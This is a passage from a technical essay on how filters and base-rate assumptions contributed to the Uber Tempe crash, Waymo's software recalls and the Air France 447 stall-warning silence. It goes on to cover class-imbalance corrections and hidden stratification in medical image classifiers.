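The software assigned no goal to an object labelled "other" and treated it as static, so the object counted as a possible obstacle only if it was already in the car's path. A system that can't identify an object has little basis for predicting where it will go, but that is a poor reason to predict that it will stay still. The software could have allowed for a range of movements instead.

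The software also discarded an object's tracking history whenever its label changed. The woman's label changed at least half a dozen times, and after most changes the software again predicted that she would stay where she was. Each sighting of her a little further across the road was evidence that she was crossing. By Bayes' theorem, the likelihood ratios from those sightings should have multiplied into a very strong case, but the software dropped the earlier sightings each time it relabeled her. Uber may have worried that a changed label meant the sensors had confused two objects and the old positions could mislead, but that is a guess.

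Finally, the software assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict that they would cross, but only from their observed movement and only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians. It never classified this woman as one. The NTSB is inconsistent about why, citing the absence of a crosswalk in one passage and the general difficulty of identifying objects in another. If the general difficulty was the reason, the missing goal may have made no difference that night, because the software never got as far as choosing a goal for a pedestrian.

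Keeping her history might not have been enough on its own. When a label lasted for more than one reading, the software predicted that she would travel along the left lane with the traffic, as a car or a cyclist would. These predictions used only a fraction of a second of history, so it is hard to say whether several seconds of sideways movement would have outweighed its assumption that she was following the lane.

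All of these assumptions are right for most objects on most roads, and crossing where she did was illegal in Arizona. But the spot was unusual. The wide median beside it had a decorative brick layout that looked like a footpath, and the city had put up four signs telling pedestrians not to cross there, evidently because it expected people to try. The stretch had no recorded pedestrian injuries in the previous ten years, though.

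### The one-second hold on emergency braking

The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, which triggered a rule called *action suppression*. The system held off braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The rule applied whenever avoiding a collision required decelerating at more than 0.71 g or increasing the braking faster than a set limit.

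Uber told the NTSB that it had added the one-second hold because of false alarms, which could have set off extreme manoeuvres. Waiting one second to check does little harm if most apparent emergencies disappear by themselves, but a car at 43 mph travels 63 feet in that time.

After the hold, the system braked as hard as its limits allowed if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow down gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. The system therefore responded most weakly to collisions it could no longer avoid. This is hard to defend even if false alarms are common, because impact speed has a large effect on whether a pedestrian survives.

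The NTSB accepted that a brief hold may be reasonable in an experimental system, where engineers expect errors. But it objected to combining the hold with a design that did not brake for a crash the car could no longer avoid, because this removed a layer of protection.

A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that removing the hold, called action suppression, would probably not have prevented the crash. The car was about 73 feet from the point of impact when the hold began. Police tests showed that it could brake at 0.92 g on that road, enough to stop from 43 mph in about 68 feet if the brakes took full effect at once. But the software limited how quickly braking could build up, so it would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach even 0.71 g. Without the hold, but with the software's braking limits in place, the car would still have hit her at between 30 and 35 mph. The 4.4 seconds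 between the first detection and the recognition of an emergency mattered more than the hold.

The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have done better, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with the factory system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, which overstates the system's performance. However, when Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, re-created the crash on a closed course with a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle, a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

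### The operator's part

Uber's design relied on the operator to handle emergencies, but the system did not alert her when the hold began. The first alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to react.

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she looked down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving. Her last look down began about six seconds before impact and lasted five. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start a response that prevented the crash.

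The Board concluded that the crash probably happened because the operator was distracted by her phone and failed to monitor the road and the driving system. It listed as contributing factors Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its weak supervision of operators and its failure to guard against their complacency. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the decision to cross there by the impaired pedestrian, whose blood test showed a high level of methamphetamine.

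Uber could have expected misconduct like the operator's. The NTSB cites research showing that people get worse at noticing an automated system's failures as the failures become rarer. This operator had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode. Uber had put a second employee in each car until the autumn before the crash, when it dropped that role partly to run more cars. It had cameras pointed at the operators but rarely reviewed the video. When it did, between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones.

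### Why 50,000 trips did not expose the fault

Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, or more than half a million miles if each trip covered the full 11.2-mile loop. Operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. Uber used motorised dummies on a closed course to train operators for such encounters, but its software never assigned a pedestrian the goal of jaywalking.

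Most encounters with jaywalkers would not have exposed the fault. Predicting that a person will stand still does no harm if they wait at the kerb or leave the lane before the car arrives. Even someone in the road would cause little trouble if the software labelled them consistently, because it could then use their movement to predict their path. The fault was dangerous only when the label was unstable and the person would reach the car's lane at the same moment as the car. Few people walked there. A city count after the crash found 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists in 24 hours, and a nearby concert had probably inflated the total.

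When a dangerous encounter did occur, an attentive operator would brake or steer, which hid the software's failure much as alert drivers hid what Ford's cruise control missed. Unless engineers replayed the data to see what the software would have done, the trip looked like a success. The 50,000 trips tested the software and the operator together, and most of them provide little evidence about the software alone.

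Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents in self-driving mode since September 2016, and in 25 of them another vehicle had rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not attribute those collisions to needless braking, but the record would have given an engineer more reason to worry about abrupt stops than about failing to stop for a pedestrian.

A track test like Thatcham's, with Uber's system driving and the operator told not to intervene until the last safe moment, would have had a good chance of revealing the problem. A cheaper check needed no dangerous encounter. Each trip produced thousands of predictions, and the log showed where each object actually was a few seconds later, so engineers could have compared the two and measured the error separately for objects whose label had just changed. Ordinary trips would have included many such cyclists, pedestrians and cars, so a systematic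 error should have been noticeable long before it killed anyone.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed nine months later, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. The new software kept an object's tracking history when its label changed, and could predict that a pedestrian would cross the road at any point. Uber removed action suppression, allowed hard braking to make an unavoidable crash less severe, and let braking build up four times as fast. It also changed the frequency of its own radars so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on, and put a second employee back in the car.

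Uber simulated the Tempe crash and found that its new software would have identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. This is weak evidence that the software would handle other cases, because Uber knew exactly which case it had to pass.

Uber shortened the hold in steps while watching for unwanted effects, and reported no increase in hard braking for false hazards, so the hold may have been stricter than necessary. But at 25 mph a car has more time to confirm a detection and a needless stop does less harm, so the result does not show that Uber could have safely removed the hold at 45 mph.

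### Waymo's recalls

Waymo runs robotaxis with nobody in the driver's seat, so no operator can correct or mask the software's mistakes. In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must file a recall report with NHTSA. Waymo owns its cars, and its recalls have mostly been software updates. Its short recall reports describe several hazards that the cars detected and still drove into.

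| Filed | Vehicles | Hazard | Remedy at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 672 | Utility poles | New software and maps |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Gates and chains | New software |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Stopped school buses | New software; NHTSA is examining whether it worked |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Flooded faster roads | Interim limits on where and when cars drive |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Freeway construction zones | New software |
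| November 2026 | 4,488 | Closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving; final remedy in development |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Police directing traffic | New software |

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo was pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley when it hit a wooden utility pole. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), such a collision required a pole within the boundaries of the road and in the car's intended path, with no hard road edge on the map between it and the driving surface. There also had to be no other object nearby that the car would avoid, and the perception software had to have assigned the pole a "low damage score".

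Waymo did not define that score and left the cause of the defect blank, so the reasoning behind the score can only be inferred. The name suggests an estimate of how much harm a collision with the object would do. A car needs some such estimate because braking for leaves and plastic bags would be dangerous. In the rule for acting, the estimate would correspond to M, the harm from a miss. When M is close to zero, no amount of evidence that an object is there can justify avoiding it. If this reading is right, the fault was that the software underestimated the harm of hitting a pole, and its estimate of how likely a pole was to be there had little to do with it.

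The software may have been scoring poles wrongly for a long time. Most poles stand behind a kerb, and the hard edge on the map would have kept the car away from them whatever their score. Waymo could have found the error without a collision by checking the scores of the many poles its cars pass every day. Within 16 days, Waymo had changed the software to improve its response to poles and added the missing edges to the map.

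**Gates and chains.** It is less clear whether Waymo's cars discounted these barriers or failed to detect them. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 16 collisions between December 2022 and December 2024, seven that the agency had identified and nine more that Waymo reported. None injured anyone. Waymo attributed the collisions to how its software detected or responded to the barriers, and again gave no cause. Some may have been failures of detection, because a chain across a driveway is thin. The software that Waymo counts as the remedy had reached the whole fleet by 26 December 2024, more than four months before the recall.

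**School buses.** US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars stopped or began to stop, but some then drove on while the lights were still flashing. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traces this to a feature that keeps its cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. The software wrongly treated the waiting car as obstructing the bus, so the car moved off.

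The feature that moves the car out of a bus's way had been in the software for some time without causing this behaviour. The trouble began in August 2025, when a release changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. Testing the feature by itself would have found nothing wrong, since moving aside for a bus is normally considerate. Engineers needed to rerun the school-bus scenarios after changing the predictor, and to keep them running until the bus had retracted its stop arm, because the car would have passed a test that ended when it stopped.

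Waymo noticed a rise in such incidents through its own monitoring and updated the fleet between 5 and 17 November 2025. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), most of the violations happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place.

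### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit (in San Antonio, according to Transport Topics). The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the defect was that Waymo's cars tended to slow down but not stop for such water on faster roads.

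Waymo did not state the cause here either. One plausible explanation is a prior that water on a road is usually shallow. That is true of nearly all wet roads, and a car that stopped for every large puddle on a fast road would endanger the traffic behind it. But the report does not rule out other explanations, such as a poor depth estimate or a rule against stopping on fast roads.

Slowing down was a graded response, but it was not enough in this case. Slowing down before deep water helps only if the car uses the extra time to decide whether to stop, because a car that enters a flood slowly can still lose control.

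As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was likely. This amounts to using a higher base rate in heavy rain, which is sensible but does not change what a car does when it meets a flood that nobody predicted. In a letter dated 11 May 2026, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway*, NHTSA told Waymo to file an amended report describing the remedy. No final remedy appears to have followed.

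### Closed freeway lanes

The construction-zone incidents began in Phoenix in April 2026, when six Waymos drove past signs closing freeway ramps, five of them on one day. On 18 May, seven more drove between cones closing off lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says a car could enter a construction zone and drive there at speed because it failed to recognise the zone, was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", or both.

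Waymo did not name the other hazards. The usual danger on a freeway is fast traffic in neighbouring lanes, and a lane behind cones is often empty, so the software may have treated the closed lane as the safest place to be. If so, it applied a rule that is correct almost everywhere on a freeway but badly wrong where people are working on foot.

A closure that misleads one Waymo car may mislead every other Waymo that arrives, because the cars share their software. With human drivers, one person's mistake is little help in predicting what the next driver will do. The shared software also lets Waymo correct every car within days once it finds a fault.

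Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and returned to freeways on 25 June. The updated software recognized construction zones better, gave them more weight against other hazards and slowed cars down when they might be in one. But eight more cars entered closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo updated its software again on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, but three cars drove into coned-off lanes days later (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). California then barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company suspended freeway trips nationwide. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events in the November recall.

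The other recall that month followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. Claims Journal reports that the car had followed the officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. The car may have stopped using earlier evidence when its view changed, as in the Tempe fault, but Waymo has not published enough detail to confirm this. Waymo completed a software fix on 6 November.

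### The recalls beside Waymo's crash rates

Waymo's overall record is very good. On 24 September 2026, Waymo reported more than 270 million driverless miles in five cities up to the end of June. It calculated that its cars had been in 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have over the same distance, a difference of 841 crashes. That implies about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,025 for human drivers. The reduction was 95% for crashes causing serious injury or death and 93% for injury crashes involving pedestrians.

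The comparison counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, which makes it harder for Waymo to look safer by blaming others. It is strong evidence that any filters in the software do much less harm on ordinary city streets than human drivers' mistakes do. A company that removed all those filters because of the recalls could easily cause more injuries.

But the figures provide little evidence about several of the hazards in the recalls. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets, so the comparison doesn't show how well the cars handle closed freeway lanes. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. The number of miles needed to establish a rate for the rarest and worst crashes is a separate statistical question.

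A crash rate also leaves out cases in which a car drives through a construction zone and happens to hit nobody. California's Department of Motor Vehicles did take such cases into account. Rivers quotes its spokesperson as saying that Waymo's freeway driving posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones where people were working.

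## The stall warning that fell silent on Air France flight 447

An aircraft's *data-validity filter* discards a sensor reading when its value or the measurement conditions fall outside a preset range. On 1 June 2009, such a filter silenced the stall warning on Air France flight 447 while the Airbus A330 was falling into the Atlantic. The aircraft had stalled so deeply that its computers classed the readings showing the stall as invalid.

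The aircraft was Air France flight 447, from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The crash killed all 228 people on board.

### How the warning worked

A wing's lift depends on its *angle of attack*, the angle at which it meets the oncoming air. Lift increases with the angle up to a maximum, then falls. Beyond that point the wing is stalled, and pilots recover by lowering the nose.

An A330's computers normally prevent a stall however hard the pilot pulls back on the stick. If they lose reliable airspeed data, they switch to a mode called *alternate law*, which lacks this protection, so the pilots must rely on a warning instead. A synthetic voice calls "stall, stall", a cricket-like noise follows and a light comes on. The warning sounds when the highest valid reading from three angle-of-attack sensors exceeds a threshold.

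The airspeed data come from three Pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that measure the pressure of the oncoming air. If all three measured speeds were below 60 knots (69 mph), the computers treated all three angle readings as invalid, so the warning could not sound. The BEA, the French agency that investigates air accidents, explains in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) that the angle sensors need enough airflow to measure properly and that the 60-knot condition was meant especially to prevent spurious warnings.

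### Why 60 knots seemed a safe limit

An angle-of-attack sensor is typically a small vane that lines up with the air flowing past it. When an aircraft is parked or taxiing, there is too little airflow to hold the vane steady, so it may point anywhere. Without the filter, pilots might hear stall warnings on the way to the runway and learn to ignore them.

The 60-knot condition has no effect in normal flight. At 35,000 feet and Mach 0.8, an A330's airspeed display shows about 270 knots, and the stall warning comes about 40 knots below that. No airliner can stay in the air at 60 knots, so nearly all readings that low come from aircraft on the ground.

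But the filter used only measured airspeed, so it applied the base rate for all aircraft to one that was plainly flying. In the air, three airspeed readings below 60 knots mean that the probes have failed or that something has gone badly wrong with the flight, and neither is a good reason to switch off the stall warning. The A330 already distinguished ground from flight for other purposes, such as setting how strongly it heated the probes. Like other hard rules, the filter acted as a prior probability of zero, so no angle-of-attack reading, however extreme, could set off the warning.

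### From the loss of airspeed to the sea

The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots at the controls, when ice crystals probably blocked the probes. The times below are in UTC.

| Time | Event | Stall warning |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | Autopilot disconnects; the pilot flying soon pulls the nose up | Two short bursts within nine seconds |
| 2:10:51 | Aircraft climbing through about 37,500 feet; angle of attack about 6° | Begins to sound continuously |
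| About 2:11:06 | All three displayed airspeeds agree, at 185 knots | Sounding |
| 2:11:42 | Captain returns | Sounding |
| About 2:11:45 | Aircraft at about 35,000 feet, falling at 10,000 feet a minute; angle of attack above 40° | Stops after 54 seconds |
| About 2:12:17 | Pilot flying lowers the nose; measured speeds become valid | Returns soon afterwards |
| 2:12:52 to 2:14:02 | Pilot flying pulls up on two occasions when the warning sounds | Stops and starts |
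| 2:14:28 | Recording ends as the aircraft hits the sea | |

Losing the airspeed data did not by itself endanger the aircraft. The BEA simulated the first 50 seconds and found that if the pilot had left the controls alone, the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left, with only small changes in height. Instead he pulled up, and the aircraft lost speed as it climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute. The investigators attributed his first pull to surprise, but could not establish why he kept pulling.

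The ice had cleared more than half a minute before the warning stopped, and the second loss of airspeed data came from the stall itself. A Pitot probe reads too low when air strikes it from well off its axis, and this aircraft was dropping steeply with its nose up. The last recorded values were 107 knots over the ground and a descent of 10,912 feet a minute, which in still air works out at about 150 knots along the flight path. There was plenty of airflow, but it came from far below the nose. The filter was designed on the assumption that a low measured speed means too little air to trust the vanes, which was wrong in the situation the warning was meant for.

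The flight control computers had already rejected all three airspeed sources, which is why the stall protection was off. The stall warning system still used those sources to check whether the readings from the angle-of-attack sensors were valid.

False airspeeds had also shortened the two early bursts. The threshold for the warning depends on Mach number, because a wing stalls at a smaller angle when it flies faster. When ice made all three Mach readings too low, the threshold rose to about 10°. The bursts lasted only 0.9 and 0.4 seconds, and the other co-pilot asked, "What is that?" With correct readings, the warning would have sounded for about four seconds longer in total.

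### A signal that worked backwards

After 2:11:45, lowering the nose brought the warning back. The angle of attack fell, the air struck the probes more directly, and the measured speed rose above 60 knots. The computers then treated the angle readings as valid again, and the warning sounded because the readings were still far above the threshold. Pulling the nose up reversed the sequence and stopped the warning.

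The alarm therefore sounded when the crew took the right action and stopped when they took the wrong one. At ordinary angles of attack, a stall warning indicates more danger than silence does, but below the 60-knot limit, silence accompanied the deeper stall. The warning returned ten times, and every valid angle-of-attack reading up to impact was at least 35°.

At least twice, the pilot flying responded to the returning warning by pulling up, which stopped it. This is weak evidence that the reversed signal misled him, because he had also pulled up for much of the time the warning was sounding continuously.

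The silence may have affected the captain more. He had missed the climb, so he had to work out the situation from what he could see and hear. The warning stopped about three seconds after he entered the cockpit. The BEA believes that he must have heard it as he approached, and that its stopping and starting made his analysis more confused.

### How much the silence mattered

The filter probably did not decide the outcome. The warning had already sounded for 54 seconds when the filter silenced it, and nobody had mentioned it. The pilot flying selected full thrust, which was part of the stall procedure at the time, but he did not reduce the angle of attack, which was the other part. The BEA judged that when the captain returned it was "doubtless already too late" to recover. Its summary of the accident does not include the 60-knot condition among the six events it lists, which run from the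 inconsistent airspeeds to the crew's failure to diagnose the stall.

The Flight Safety Foundation writes that the crew did not act on the warning while it worked because they either believed it was spurious or mistook the shaking of the stalled aircraft for a sign of excessive speed. The BEA treats both explanations as possibilities, along with a third, that the pilots never took in the sound. An alert for leaving the assigned altitude had sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning began. Under heavy workload, people tend to favour what they see over what they hear, and there was no clear visual sign of the stall. The display normally marks the stall speed on the airspeed scale, but the mark disappears when the computers reject the airspeeds.

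Pilots also had some reason to distrust the warning. An Airbus bulletin of June 2004 had listed an "undue stall warning" among the possible symptoms of false speed or altitude readings. At cruising altitude in alternate law, moderate turbulence is enough to set the warning off briefly. The BEA found that almost all the crews who had heard it in similar incidents thought it surprising and irrelevant, and concluded that other crews might well have ignored the first bursts too. This cry-wolf effect limits what a better filter could have achieved. Pilots might still have ignored a warning that sounded all the way down, though at least the wrong action would no longer have silenced it.

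A second validity check may have done as much harm as the first. The *flight director* is a pair of bars on the main display that show the pilot which way to steer. The bars disappeared when the computers had fewer than two valid airspeed sources and reappeared automatically when two sources agreed, which implied that the guidance was sound. When the continuous stall warning began, the bars were guiding the pilot to climb at 1,400 feet a minute, and the BEA thinks the pilot may have followed them. Two sources can agree and still be wrong, because the same ice can block both. In two earlier incidents, crews re-engaged the autopilot when two speeds matched but were both wrong.

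### Why certification and earlier incidents did not expose it

Test pilots do not take an airliner to an angle of attack of 40°. At high altitude they stop when the shaking, called *buffet*, becomes strong enough to deter them from going further. Airbus flew special tests after the crash and found that this happens at about 10° in conditions like those of flight 447. There were no data beyond the tested range. The BEA's simulation had to stop three seconds after the continuous warning began, because the mathematical model of the aircraft was valid only within limits known from flight tests. Training simulators had the same limits.

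The stall protection also made flight beyond those limits seem less relevant. According to an Airbus training manual, the protections made training in recovery from unusual attitudes unnecessary. The certification authorities accepted that pilots would not have to pull harder on the stick as the aircraft slowed towards a stall, because the protections would normally prevent one. Once the protections had gone, the pilot lacked that cue as well. The BEA thinks this could be one reason he did not recognise the stall.

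As with Uber's 50,000 trips, incidents in service revealed almost nothing about the problem with the filter. Between February 2005 and March 2009, airlines told Airbus of 16 cases in which ice or water had probably blocked at least two probes on an A330 or A340 in cruise. The stall warning sounded briefly in six, and the highest angle of attack recorded was 4.5°. Airbus concluded each time that the systems had worked as designed. That was correct, but none of the aircraft came near the conditions in which the 60-knot limit mattered in a stall.

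Airbus had classified sudden losses of airspeed data as "major", the second lowest of four severity levels, because it assumed that crews were trained in a procedure for them. The BEA studied 13 such events and found no sign that any crew had applied the procedure. On 30 March 2009, two months before the crash, the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wrote that the incidents did not justify making airlines replace the airspeed probes.

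Earlier accidents were more informative than the test record. In 1974, the crew of a Northwest Airlines Boeing 727 flew with unheated, iced-up probes, mistook the stall warning for high-speed buffet, and stalled. In 1996, a Birgenair Boeing 757 with a blocked probe crashed into the sea after its crew received overspeed and stall warnings together. These accidents had shown that measured airspeed could, in rare cases, be badly wrong during a stall, but the filter relied on it to judge whether the angle sensors had enough airflow.

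Engineers could have found the fault on the ground by feeding made-up inputs to the warning computer, without an accurate model of a stalled A330. If the inputs described an aircraft in flight with an angle of attack of 40° and a measured speed that drifted from 70 knots to 50 and back, the warning would have stopped and restarted. To think of this test, someone would first have had to ask whether a stall could itself push the airspeed reading below the limit. A list of the sensors' valid ranges would have been a natural place to start.

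### Changes after the crash and the court rulings

The BEA made 41 recommendations. According to the magazine Flying, they included a review of how stall warnings work at very low airspeeds. In its analysis, the agency suggested that a permanently active warning might help when ice or other particles disrupt speed measurements. Such a warning would need another way to avoid false alarms on the ground, perhaps a switch that detects weight on the wheels. The agency also argued for a visual stall signal and questioned whether the flight director should reappear automatically.

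Within months of the crash, EASA ordered airlines to replace the probe model fitted to flight 447 on all A330s and A340s. In 2010 Airbus revised its stall procedure so that pilots lower the nose first and adjust thrust afterwards. Both changes make a deep stall less likely, but neither alters what the warning does when measured speed falls below 60 knots.

In April 2023 a French court acquitted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter. Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026) reports that the court found errors of "imprudence" but no indisputable causal link with the accident. On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal reversed that decision and held the two companies "solely and entirely responsible", according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026). The appeal court fined each company €225,000,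 the maximum. Airbus said it planned to appeal.

The appeal court said Air France and Airbus should have addressed known risks sooner, including probe icing and inadequate pilot training, according to Airways' *Air France Airbus found guilty in AF447 crash*. Both risks concern why the aircraft stalled and why the crew did not recover, rather than the logic that silenced the warning.

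## Class imbalance in medical image classifiers and triage

Engineers chose the A330's 60-knot limit, so a design reviewer could have asked when it would be wrong. A classifier trained on examples can learn an equally strong assumption that a case is harmless, without anyone having chosen or documented it. This usually results from *class imbalance*, where one class greatly outnumbers another in the training data. Medical data are nearly always imbalanced because most people who have a scan or ask about a symptom are not seriously ill.

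### How training builds in the base rate

An image classifier gives each possible class a score, called a *logit*. It turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the total. Developers usually train it with *cross-entropy*, a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave the correct class. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true ones. By Bayes' theorem, the ideal score for class y on image x is then

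score = log P(x | y) + log P(y) + a constant shared by all classes

Each class's score has one term that depends on how typical the image is of that class and another that is the natural logarithm of the class's share of the training data. If 1% of the training X-rays show a collapsed lung and 99% are healthy, the second term puts "collapsed lung" 4.6 points behind "healthy" regardless of the image.

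Each training image raises the score of its correct class and lowers the scores of the other classes in proportion to the probability the model gave them. With 99 healthy images for every diseased one, training lowers the disease score 99 times for each time it raises it. These changes balance only when the model's average probability of disease is about 1%.

This is correct if future patients resemble the training set and the system only needs accurate probabilities. But when a disease is rare, the training set may have only a hundred X-rays of it, too few to show all the forms it takes. The arithmetic that corrects a skewed prior can't supply the missing examples.

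### Logit adjustment

Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, remove the prior by subtracting it. Write f(y) for the model's score for class y, and π(y) for that class's share of the training data. Instead of choosing the class with the highest f(y), the system chooses the one with the highest

f(y) − τ × log π(y)

The number τ is normally 1, but developers can tune it, since the probabilities from neural networks are often inaccurate. With τ at 1 this is an old technique, and it amounts to Elkan's correction for a changed base rate with equal shares as the new base rate. Here is how it works for one X-ray:

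| | Healthy | Collapsed lung |
|---|---|---|
| Share of training images | 99% | 1% |
| Score | 3.00 | 0.00 |
| Probability | 95.3% | 4.7% |
| Score after adjustment | 3.01 | 4.61 |
| Probability after adjustment | 16.9% | 83.1% |

The model originally classified this X-ray as healthy. But a collapsed lung is about five times as likely as a healthy one to produce this image, so the adjusted system raises an alarm.

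With two classes, the adjustment moves the threshold from 50% to the base rate, here 1%. By the rule for acting, that threshold is right if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. The method therefore bases the relative harm of a miss on the rarity of the disease, which has no medical justification. A hospital that knows how much harm each error does should set the threshold from those harms instead.

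Menon and colleagues measured the *balanced error*, the average of the error rates for each class, so that a rare class counts as much as a common one. They used a version of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with 100 times as many images of the most common class as of the rarest. Ordinary training gave a balanced error of 27.2%. Adjustment, a one-line change, reduced it to 22.6%, or to 19.1% with the best value of τ. On iNaturalist, a large collection of wildlife photographs, the error fell from 38.7% to 34.0%. Most of the error remained on both datasets.

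One reason is that Elkan's correction assumes each class looks the same in both settings, which is doubtful for rare classes. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) points out that a few examples represent a class badly. A later refinement, *Prior2Posterior* (2024), replaces the label counts with the model's learned prior, estimated from its average output. This raised accuracy by 0.2 to 1.7 percentage points when applied to a dozen existing results on two image collections. The small gains suggest that the label counts were already a good enough estimate of the prior, and that most of the remaining difficulty had other causes.

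### Reweighting, resampling and calibration

Developers can also correct for class imbalance during training. *Reweighting* multiplies the penalty for each mistake on a rare class, typically by one over the class's share. Menon and colleagues explain that this often achieves little with large neural networks, because a model that can fit every training example perfectly has a penalty of zero whatever the weights. *Resampling* shows the model the few rare examples more often but adds no new ones.

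*How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) compares resampling with logit adjustment on a set of photographs with 100 classes and a 100-to-1 imbalance. All three versions below also used the paper's own method of varying the training images. The figures are percentages of images classified correctly.

| Method | All classes | Common | Medium | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 45.8 | 64.3 | 49.7 | 18.2 |
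| Logit adjustment | 47.2 | 62.4 | 48.8 | 26.1 |
| Both | 45.0 | 48.7 | 51.0 | 31.4 |

Logit adjustment did better on rare classes and lost little on common ones. Combining it with the other method corrected for the same imbalance twice, which gained five points on rare classes and lost nearly 14 on common ones. That might still be a good trade for a safety system, but someone should choose it deliberately.

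Rebalancing also changes what the scores mean. A model is *calibrated* if, among patients to whom it gives a 5% probability of disease, about 5% have it. Menon and colleagues show that building the adjustment into training makes the model estimate probabilities for an imaginary population in which all classes are equally common. Resampling to equal shares aims at the same probabilities. For the X-ray above, such a model would report 83% when the true probability is about 5%, badly misleading a doctor who took the score literally. Moving the threshold after training avoids the problem because the original probability is still available. Developers who have already rebalanced can convert the scores back with Elkan's formula if they know the base rate where the system will be used.

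### Collapsed lungs with and without chest drains

These methods all correct an imbalance between labels, but in medicine an imbalance within a single label may be more dangerous. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) studies *hidden stratification*, where a label such as "lung cancer" covers several visibly different conditions and a model does poorly on some of them without anyone noticing.

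Their main example is *pneumothorax*, or collapsed lung, in which air leaks into the space around the lung. It can kill if left untreated but is usually harmless once treated. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out.

The data came from CXR14, a public set of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, with labels for 14 conditions. A radiologist reviewed the mistakes of an existing model that reproduced a well-known classifier and found that many of the collapsed lungs (pneumothorax) it had missed had no drain. The radiologist then marked whether each pneumothorax in the test set had a drain, and the team measured the model's performance on each group.

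| Pneumothorax cases | Share of cases | AUROC | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a chest drain | 80% | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Without a chest drain | 20% | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| All | 100% | 0.87 | |

The overall AUROC is lower than an 80:20 weighted average of the other two, which would be about 0.91, so the groups probably had different comparison images, but the gap is still far too large to ignore. The model had apparently learned to look for the tube, which is easier to see than the faint edge of a collapsed lung. This worked well in the archive, where the absence of a tube was evidence of health, but it would work very badly in an emergency department, where the patients who most need the diagnosis don't have a tube yet.

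Ordinary testing could not reveal the fault because the test images came from the same archive and had the same 80% share of treated cases. The overall AUROC of 0.87 closely matched the published result for the original classifier, so the replication looked successful. The fault showed up once a radiologist labeled the images for one extra feature.

How visible a condition is and how well people have labelled it can matter more to a classifier than how common it is. In a set of hip X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital, a model with an AUROC of 0.994 found 98.1% of 643 fractures, but only 91.1% of cervical fractures (breaks in the neck of the thigh bone) and 90.0% of subtle fractures. Cervical fractures made up 13% of the total but, by the paper's figures, about seven of the twelve misses, which is consistent with rarity being the cause. But on MURA, a set of limb X-rays labelled normal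 or abnormal, the model did best on images containing metal hardware (AUROC 0.98), which made up 11% of the abnormal cases, and worst on degenerative joint disease (0.76), which made up 43%. Hardware is easy to see, while joint disease is subtle, and the original labellers had marked only 60% of its cases as abnormal.

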